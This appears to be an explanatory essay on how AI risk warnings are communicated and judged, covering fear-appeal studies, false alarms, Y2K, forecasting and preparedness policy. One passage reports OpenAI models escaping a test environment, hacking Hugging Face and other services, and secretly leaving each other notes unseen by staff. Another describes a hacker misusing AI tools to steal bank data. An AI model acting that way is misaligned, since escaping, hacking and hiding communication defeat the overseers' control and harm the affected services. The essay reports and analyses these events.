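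In 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones. If the same is true of messages about AI, a writer who has already described a hospital losing its computers for a week may not get more people to act by also describing human extinction.

Alarming messages also had a larger average effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than something they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Choosing a family password is the first kind of action, and keeping up with what AI can do is the second.

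About four-fifths of the samples behind these results concerned health, and most of the studies did not check whether the messages had frightened anyone. The researchers did not assign reassurance or one-off actions at random across the 248 samples, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gaps. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, warned that fear appeals were not a cure-all because their effect was small, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

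### Newer evidence, and what people actually do

In a later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages worked better when they said the recommended action was effective. Telling people they were capable of taking it made no clear difference, but only one experiment had varied that reassurance separately.

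The effect also differed by topic:

| Topic | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16 | 0.55 |
| Vaccines, disease and weight | 30 | 0.52 |
| Smoking | 29 | 0.27 |
| Driving | 6 | 0.13 |
| Environment | 11 | 0.06 |

One possible reason is that a vaccine protects the person who gets it, while one person who drives less makes no visible difference to the climate. The experiments differed in other ways too, and Tannenbaum and colleagues had found a larger effect, 0.24, for environmental and social topics. Still, many dangers from AI resemble climate change in that most individuals can do little about them. A nurse who reads about AI agents attacking hospitals can't secure the hospital's network. Its managers can, but about half of Bigsby and Albarracín's samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22, so the results are weak evidence of how managers or officials respond.

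Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference to vaccination. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok found only six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

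### False alarms

A cautious government will raise many false alarms, as the example of 1,000 possible threats showed. If each false alarm makes people less willing to respond (the cry-wolf effect), caution could eventually leave a country less prepared.

In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with another. They generally showed less fear the second time. But people can take a precaution without being very afraid, so later researchers also measured what people did.

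In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, then decided whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. Students who received advice with more false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often.

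InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the effect was statistically significant but moderate among 354 students. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms made little difference. Telling the students the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2016) reports a similar result from another experimental game. Firm advice to take a precaution lost credibility after false alarms, because it had sounded more certain than it was. Probabilities were better at getting people to take the precaution, while firm advice was better at getting them to carry on as normal. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each.

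Evidence from real emergencies is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that Americans in counties with more false tornado warnings were less likely to protect themselves when a warning came. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated.

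People may forgive a false alarm more readily when the threat was real than when the warning system was faulty. They can see that a hurricane was real even if it changed course. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the warning system repeatedly went off when nothing was wrong. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, and eventually nobody joined him, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. This is one town's experience, so the evidence is only suggestive.

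These findings are hard to apply to AI because weather warnings prove right or wrong within hours or days, while an AI warning may stay unresolved for years. Advice such as "Practise working without your computers" might damage trust in whoever issues it less than a warning that names a year, because it can't be publicly proved wrong when the year passes. Nobody has tested this, and people may also tire of advice to prepare for something that never seems to come.

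### Admitting uncertainty

Many scientists and journalists worry, as Lifland did about AI 2027's model, that people will dismiss their work if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In one experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". All participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

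| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number with a verbal hedge | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Giving a number as a range hardly affected trust in it, while adding a verbal hedge lowered trust by a full point. Across four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the hedge by 0.55. Neither lowered trust in the source much. Even on immigration, a divisive subject, people responded to uncertainty in much the same way whatever their existing views.

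The researchers then tested the idea on the BBC News website. Some readers of an article about unemployment saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". None of the versions reduced trust. But in both the laboratory and the BBC test, the word "estimated" alone did not make people see the number as noticeably more uncertain. A single word such as "scenario" may likewise do little to make readers see a story as uncertain.

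These experiments concerned facts about the present, so their results may not apply to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with COVID-19 figures, the largest involving 10,519 people. Ranges again had little effect on trust, including when the figures were estimates of the future. That suggests Lifland could have stated a range of dates without losing much trust, although a range of several decades is much wider than any in the 2020 experiments.

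### Experiments on messages about AI

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present problems such as misinformation and lost jobs, which already worried them more. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not treat the two as alternatives.

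Messages about extinction may be poor at getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least. The researchers work for organisations that want to build public pressure for AI regulation, so they were looking for messages that would win support for a campaign. Such messages might not lead anyone to prepare for an emergency.

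Trippenbach and colleagues blame the poor result partly on people's tendency to become defensive when reminded of death. But Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several predictions from the theory behind this explanation and found no support for them. Messages that mentioned death generally worked about as well as messages that did not. A better explanation may be efficacy, meaning whether people think they can do something about the threat. A parent can limit a child's use of a chatbot this evening but has no comparably obvious way to prevent human extinction.

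*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey taken before and after a talk at a Harvard book event in March 2026. It measured how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority they would give to preventing one. A survey like this can show whether a talk changed people's minds, but not whether they did anything differently afterwards. People who go to a talk about existential risk are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

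None of these studies compares "be ready for this, whenever it comes" with "this will happen by 2030" or "this could kill everyone". Research on other topics gives some reason to doubt that changing the wording would do much. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) found no significant difference in resistance between messages about what people would gain by following advice and messages about what they would lose by ignoring it. But messages about preparedness and messages about doom differ in more than whether they emphasize gains or losses, so this finding doesn't settle whether one would work better than the other.

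Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether alarming messages lead people to prepare. They could send small businesses the same facts about AI-run cyberattacks in one of the three wordings, chosen at random, and check a month later how many in each group had made an offline copy of their records. Every version would have to recommend making the copy, because if only the preparedness version did, any success it had might come from the advice instead of the wording.

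### An alarm that came with advice

In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening*, a widely shared essay that compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic changed most people's lives. He warned readers that AI would soon disrupt their work and advised them to practise with AI tools for an hour a day and build up their savings.

In Witte's terms, Shumer described a severe threat that would affect his readers personally, then gave them something they could do about it. Saving money is a robust choice because it would help someone who lost a job for any reason, even if Shumer was wrong about the timing. The daily hour of practice is a harder request, because fear appeals have less effect on repeated behaviour. It is also less certain to work, since knowing how to use AI may not protect anyone's job if AI becomes able to do most office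 work without help.

The comparison with the pandemic probably made the threat easier to imagine. But readers know what happened after February 2020, so the comparison also implied a confident forecast that a great disruption was close. A reader could reject that forecast and still accept the advice about savings. The essay's popularity shows that it attracted attention, but not how many readers started saving.

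### Concern is not preparation

Many Americans are already worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

People can be worried about AI and still think other problems matter more. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey from June 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI may have moved up the list since then, but high concern in a poll does not show that it has.

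People can easily tell a pollster that AI worries them, but preparing takes time and money, and most people have no control over the systems that would need protecting. Officials who want to know how well prepared a country is would learn more by asking its hospitals when they last practised working without computers than by polling the public about AI. A hospital that practised last month is better prepared for an AI-run cyberattack than one that never has, even if its managers planned the drill only for floods.

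## How can a warning be judged if acting on it prevents the harm?

If people act on a warning and no harm follows, they may conclude that the danger was never real. Writers on disasters call this the preparedness paradox, because good preparation can make itself look unnecessary. But people who sell useless precautions can also claim to have prevented the harm. In *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) imagined a German town that hired expensive "rat preventers" just before the year 1000. When no rats appeared, the city fathers complained that they had wasted their money, though they could not tell from the lack of rats whether the preventers had done anything.

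The best evidence about whether a warning was right comes from people who did not act on it. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A real danger will cause harm 90% of the time if nobody prepares and 10% of the time if everyone does. If everyone prepares and no harm occurs, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. If nobody prepares and no harm occurs, it falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

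### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many computers might have read the year as 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts spending on the problem by American government and business at about $100 billion and gives worldwide estimates of $320 billion to $500 billion.

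Engineers could see what would happen without repairs by setting a computer's clock forward. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes several such tests. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. But serious faults in machinery were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates and 4% of those, about three controllers, had a problem. In late 1998 analysts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but a year later, after more testing, they expected 0.001% to fail.

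Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight, and engineers corrected most of them quickly. In one of the worst, a program used by nine British hospitals gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. A faulty repair cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's work on the Y2K bug, said in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the lack of widespread failures showed the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been trivial. But widespread failures would also have shown that the problem was serious, so by this reasoning the programme would have been justified whatever happened.

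### Countries that spent little

In September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. None of them suffered a serious disruption. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin argued from this that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body had first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe had done almost nothing. Many small businesses had waited to see what broke.

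Quiggin also thought governments could have known this earlier. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. Nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year. If ten such failures had been going to happen, each with a 35% chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of none occurring that year would have been 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. Companies did hide problems. In surveys before the new year, over 70% said they had already had some. But failures that companies could fix without anyone noticing were probably not very serious.

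The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up by the United Nations and the World Bank to help countries prepare, replied that the low spenders had done more than they appeared to. It estimated spending per telephone line to adjust roughly for the number of computers in each country. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Late starters also paid less for the same work, because new software had cut the cost of repairs from $1 or $2 per line of code to a few cents. The Senate Special Committee added that countries had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, and that some had kept extra staff ready or switched to manual operation.

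These are good reasons not to treat Italy as a country that ignored the warning. The comparison of spending is weaker because it puts United States spending at $34 billion, about a third of the usual estimate. If that figure covers only 1999, it leaves out much of what early starters spent, and the real gap with Italy was wider. Cheap repairs also don't explain why small businesses that made none did so well.

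The evidence suggests that repairing critical systems for Y2K was worthwhile but that much of the other work was not. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls official advice to check even microwave ovens. Nobody can say how much money was wasted, because neither the Australian nor the American government seriously compared the costs with the benefits.

### Forecasts that change what happens

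A forecast can affect the outcome it describes, an effect called reflexivity. Some forecasts prevent the outcome they predict. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another route, the jam may never form. Taleb and colleagues argue that once people have responded to a forecast, nobody can judge it simply by whether it came true.

Other forecasts come true because people act on them. Before 2000, governments feared that worried customers would drain banks of cash, and at least one bank did run out and close for a day, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The best-known case in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the chip industry planned around it. Every company expected its rivals to keep up with the trend, so none could risk falling behind. Gordon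 Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Even an arbitrary prediction can fulfil itself. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, after an AI had predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose when it always predicted two, because more people came to take two, but hardly changed when it always predicted one. A prediction may therefore need some other influence, such as a reward for going along with it, to fulfil itself.

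### Do AI forecasts speed up the race?

Some critics worry that forecasts of an AI race encourage governments and companies to join it. The researcher Saffron Huang responded to AI 2027 by calling attempts at accurate prediction "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", according to Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. AI 2027 had anticipated this kind of objection in a footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, which says that its writers are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events will not happen. The footnote addresses their motives, but a forecast can encourage a race even if its author wants to prevent one.

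Race language has reached policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a commission set up by Congress called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and that the later American AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. OpenAI has argued that certain regulations would hurt America's chances against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story that China is racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. China might still feel forced to race if it came to believe that story.

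*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a possible reason why such beliefs would be dangerous. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. A government that wrongly believed it was losing might also cut corners. But these were people playing a game, and the experiment did not test the effect of publishing a forecast.

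None of this shows how much forecasts have sped up AI development. The commission's call came before AI 2027, so that story cannot have caused it, and companies had commercial reasons to hurry anyway. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of fast progress can attract money and talent, but can also prompt regulation or help safety researchers coordinate. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, though it is reasonable to worry that forecasts speed up development.

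### Fauci's 100,000 infections a day

On 30 June 2020, Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading expert on infectious disease, warned that the country's new coronavirus infections could rise from about 40,000 a day to 100,000. Taleb and colleagues argued that nobody should judge this warning by its accuracy, because it was a signal of what could happen if people failed to act.

The number alone is a poor test of Fauci's warning, because he said infections could reach 100,000 a day if the trend did not turn around. Recorded infections rose to nearly 70,000 a day in July, fell by about half by September, and passed 100,000 in early November. Someone who checked only the number could have called the warning false in September and correct in November without considering whether the condition had been met.

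People could still have assessed Fauci's warning by checking its reasoning and watching how infections changed over the following weeks. Its mechanism was sound, because each infected person can infect several others, and recorded infections had nearly doubled in the second half of June. At that pace, they would have risen from 40,000 a day to about 80,000 by mid-July and 100,000 in under three weeks. The actual figure in mid-July was about 60,000, so the spread had slowed. Researchers could then ask whether it had slowed more where people had taken more precautions. If it had slowed just as much elsewhere, that would have counted against the warning.

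Fauci could have made his warning easier to judge by giving a date and saying what would count as turning around. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a public forecasting system, recommends wording predictions in the form "if no action is taken, then ..." to make them less likely to be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Readers then also know which condition to check. Taleb and colleagues agree that some warnings are frivolous, and officials need some way of checking warnings to tell these from serious ones.

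Taleb and colleagues compare warnings about a pandemic to warnings about a hurricane, but hurricane warnings are easier to check. Boarding up windows does not change the wind, so meteorologists can measure how strong the storm was even if nobody was hurt. Precautions against a virus reduce the number of infections, which is what forecasters are trying to predict. Some dangers from AI are like the hurricane. Testers can find out whether an AI agent can break into a copy of a bank's network, however well real banks have protected themselves. They can't test whether two countries would have entered an AI race if nobody had warned of one.

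### "It is only a scenario"

Scenarios raise a different problem, because their writers can avoid being wrong. Suppose a writer describes an AI-run attack on the banks in 2029, with names, dates and sums of money. The writer can claim to have foreseen the attack if it happens, and can say that it was only a scenario if it doesn't. By then, the details may have persuaded many readers that the attack was coming.

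Readers can still test any advice that comes with the story. If the writer wants banks to spend $10 million to prevent a $200 million loss, the advice makes financial sense only if the attack has at least a 5% chance of happening, even if the precaution is certain to work. The writer should be willing to defend a probability of at least 5%, but does not have to predict the attack. AI 2027 is less open to this criticism than most scenarios because its authors later graded it against events.

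Sceptics can avoid being proved wrong in similar ways. Some treat a missed date as proof that there was no danger, even when the forecaster had thought a later date quite likely. Others point to the lack of harm without asking who prepared. Thomas, who led a large consultancy's work on the year-2000 bug, complains that people now use the bug as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. A sceptic who calls a danger exaggerated without saying what would show otherwise is as hard to refute as someone who says "it is only a scenario".

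Quiggin took more of a risk by publishing his doubts about the year-2000 bug in 1998 and 1999, when widespread failures could still have proved him wrong.

### A test for public warnings

Readers can ask four questions about any public warning. The table gives the answers for the year-2000 bug and for the earlier example of AI agents attacking power companies. The answers about AI are illustrative.

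| Question | The year-2000 bug | AI agents attacking power companies |
|---|---|---|
| Under what conditions will the harm happen? | Nobody repairs or replaces critical systems that misread the date. | Agents keep getting better at hacking, and the companies' defences stay as they are. |
| What should we see first? | Serious failures during 1999 in organisations that have made no repairs. | By the end of 2027, an agent breaks into a copy of a power company's control system in a test. |
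| What would change the author's mind? | Tests find far fewer faulty chips than expected. | Agents repeatedly fail that test while improving at other kinds of hacking. |
| What does it cost to act wrongly? | Billions spent on needless repairs, or hospitals and payment systems that stop working. | A few days of practice a year, or a million people without power for three days. |

Whoever issues the warning has to answer the second and third questions in advance. Otherwise, almost anything that happens can seem to support the warning. Before the end of 1999, both answers for the year-2000 bug indicated a smaller danger, and governments could have moved money from routine systems to critical ones.

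Some disasters might come without early signs, so a warning could still be right even if it specifies none. The harm that would result from acting on a mistaken warning then matters more. Power companies could reasonably practise manual operation on thin evidence, because practice takes few resources and would also help after a storm. Someone who wants to ban AI agents from the power grid should have to give better answers to the other questions.

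Officials also have their own reasons to accept a warning. Quiggin points out that managers who paid for unnecessary repairs before 2000 risked little, while those who waited could have faced lawsuits if anything failed. He suggests officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once argued against proposed saints. That person should answer the same four questions.

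## Should public debate about AI centre on preparedness?

People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can still agree on many precautions that require little sacrifice, so preparedness is a good place for public debate to start. Preparedness is much less helpful for debating drastic measures, such as an international halt to AI development, because the case for those rests on forecasts that experts dispute.

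### The case for preparedness

Sarma and colleagues want officials to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures because governments will have to act before experts agree on a timeline. They think a good strategy should be robust to shocks, flexible enough to serve new objectives, and adaptive enough to handle unexpected developments. Even a sound investment made this year may be too small if AI improves faster than planners assumed.

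They make eight recommendations. Three are for officials, who should treat forecasts as material for scenarios instead of planning around one date, build capacity and choose triggers in advance, and ask forecasters how a particular policy would change the outcome. The other five would improve forecasting itself, for example by paying independent researchers to look for errors in influential models and by testing AI systems outside the companies that build them.

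Even RAND's version of preparedness needs forecasters. RAND wants less argument about dates, but most of its recommendations are about forecasting. It explains that a government that plans to change course needs to know when to do it, and that it can use better measurements to decide what to watch.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that planning for a difficult future often produces tools that work in easier ones. A hospital that can run for three days without computers after an AI-run attack can also cope with a faulty software update. This isn't always true. Keeping American missiles ready for a surprise attack made an accidental war more likely.

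The first International AI Safety Report (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, so a government may have to decide what to do about a danger before there is much evidence. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to prepare. The report mentions two ways some governments and companies try to manage this: early warning systems that trigger specific measures when new evidence appears, and requirements that developers show a model is safe before releasing it.

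Preparedness makes it easier to act under uncertainty when a measure costs little and helps even if the danger never appears. But it doesn't help a government decide whether to stop a large industry when the evidence is weak.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position from a sceptical starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adapt. They don't ask governments to rely on this forecast, and prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their aim is resilience, a society's ability to keep working after a shock. Their proposals include hiring technical experts in government, protecting whistleblowers, and helping defenders use AI to find software flaws before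 attackers do.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind AI 2027. One side had published a story in which superintelligence arrives within three years, and the other thought this very unlikely. They still agreed on several things:

- AI companies should be more open about their work, with outside audits and reporting of incidents.
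- Governments need people who can follow and understand what the AI industry is doing.
- AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.
- Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.
- It would be bad if a company secretly used AI to improve AI at great speed, and governments should watch for this.

This is good evidence that people can agree on preparations without agreeing about the future. But five people writing in a magazine did not have to divide a budget or draft a law. They agreed that AI able to outperform people at almost everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but their largest disagreement, about how likely it was to arrive soon, remained unresolved.

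People who favour "resilience" can also disagree about which policies provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies never being hacked or making a serious mistake. Someone who worries more about criminals using freely downloadable models would call the same restriction sensible preparation.

### A danger with no second chance

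The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), begins with measures to stop anyone from building it for 20 years. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. If they are right, emergency drills and reporting lines would not help.

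Yudkowsky and Soares do not need a date to argue for a ban. They compare the future to an ice cube in hot water, which will certainly melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. So they could accept the preparedness framing's call to act without settling *when* the danger will arrive. But they reject acting without settling *whether* it will, because their whole case for a ban is that disaster would follow without one.

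The best reply is that governments also have to prepare to stop AI development. They would need to know where the largest data centres are, be able to inspect them, and decide who can order a shutdown. These arrangements take years to set up and would also help enforce a weaker agreement. But they are useful against superintelligence only if governments use them in time, so somebody still has to judge how close the danger is.

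Campaigners for a ban also object that planning for superintelligence makes it seem acceptable. Herman Kahn faced the same complaint about planning for nuclear war. In a 1961 review in *Scientific American*, the mathematician James Newman called Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* "a moral tract on mass murder". Governments later rehearsed for nuclear war while negotiating treaties to limit the weapons, so planning for a disaster does not rule out trying to prevent it.

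Still, planners can take it for granted that AGI will be built. Sarma and colleagues want the United States to be ready to lead in AI whether AGI comes early or late. An official who works only from that goal may never consider whether anyone should build AGI. Planners can correct this by including a future in which governments decide to delay or prevent superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2040*.

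### Expensive measures and explicit odds

Some forecasters argue that people should state probabilities before asking for costly precautions. Anyone who ranks precautions already relies on implicit probabilities, and hiding them does more harm when more money is at stake.

The case for preparing early often rests on the claim that preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, the damage could be severe. If they prepare now and it arrives in 2050, they will only have trained their experts sooner than necessary. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this reasoning to justify almost any expense, because they can always point to a worse catastrophe.

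A precaution's break-even probability is the chance of a loss above which preventing it is worth the cost. Disagreement about the odds affects a decision only when the estimates fall on different sides of that figure. Suppose an incident-reporting scheme costs $20 million and would prevent a $2 billion loss. It is worth paying for if the loss has more than a 1% chance of happening. Suppose also that halting advanced AI development for a year costs $500 billion and would prevent a $5 trillion loss. The halt is worth paying for if the chance of that loss is above 10%. An expert who puts the chance of each loss at 3% and another who puts it at 30% would both pay for the reporting scheme but disagree about the halt.

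If critics demand a precise probability of an AI catastrophe, supporters of preparedness can fairly reply that nobody has reliable odds, so insisting on them would mean never acting. But a campaigner for a halt can still say how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify one, and then argue that it is at least that likely.

Agreeing on the odds of AI risks would not end the debate over policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still want different policies, because they weigh security and innovation differently.

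### Speculation and over-preparation

Critics of AI alarm, including Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, object that scenarios bring speculation into policy by presenting it as planning. An emergency exercise begins with the disaster already under way, so nobody has to show that it could happen. Participants may leave thinking that the disaster is more likely than they did before.

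Planners can reduce this problem by starting from past events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. This would have sounded speculative a few years ago, but companies can now rehearse for it without assuming anything new. However, an escape from a test does not show that AI systems could take over a country.

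The critics are also right that over-preparation can do harm. Sarma and colleagues list rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups cannot, limits on open models that leave power with a few laboratories, and restrictions that keep defenders from using AI. Restrictions of this last kind can leave people less prepared. For example, a bank that is not allowed to use AI agents to search for flaws in its own software would be less ready for criminals who use them.

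Planners can best answer this objection by choosing measures that would be worth having anyway, such as manual drills and better software security, which have benefits today. A licensing system whose only purpose is to control AI systems that nobody has built yet has no such benefits, so its supporters have to show that those AI systems are likely enough to justify it.

### Harms that already exist

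In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that imagined catastrophes distracted people from real harms, including worker exploitation, data taken without permission, and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted regulation that dealt with what companies were already doing.

Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms. The experiments did not test whether catastrophe crowds present harms off legislative agendas. Legislating on two problems is harder than worrying about both. If a committee holds one hearing on AI this year and spends it on blackouts, it cannot also question officials about software that wrongly refuses people welfare payments.

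Preparations for a catastrophic attack can often help with smaller ones too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations. A hacker allegedly used AI tools, including DeepSeek's models, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. A team that could respond to a catastrophic attack on the banks could also help those customers.

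This overlap depends on how officials design the measure. If an incident-reporting scheme covers only escaped AI agents and attacks on infrastructure, it will miss the faulty welfare software. Critics of hypothetical futures would have good reason to oppose that version and support one that also covers such software.

### Preparedness instead of binding limits

Others complain that companies talk about preparedness to avoid limits that someone else could enforce. OpenAI calls its main safety policy the Preparedness Framework. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give this complaint some support, though both companies also made real sacrifices.

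OpenAI had promised in its framework to pause development and work out better safeguards if a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was pausing some work and could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, were still on hold.

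Forlini wrote that day that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said only that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

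So OpenAI used its trigger 25 days before it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. Forlini reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI expected its new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. Under the new procedures, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must stop the run.

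But OpenAI had written the threshold, tested the model and judged the result itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. It had good reasons to do so, since it had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. Still, a company that can rewrite its own threshold could also weaken it when a valuable model gets close to it.

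The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how little outsiders can check. The team assessed catastrophic risks, and in August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety.

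Whether anyone still considers all the risks together matters more than whether "disbanded" is the right word. A model's hacking skills could help someone steal biological data, for example, and separate specialists might each miss the connection. OpenAI's answer implies that the head of safety would catch this, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is true.

### Rehearsing for the day after

In October, Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs "preparedness exercises" and said its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

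According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe no regulation can pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. They expect some Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly, and think Congress may lack the expertise to deal with the issue.

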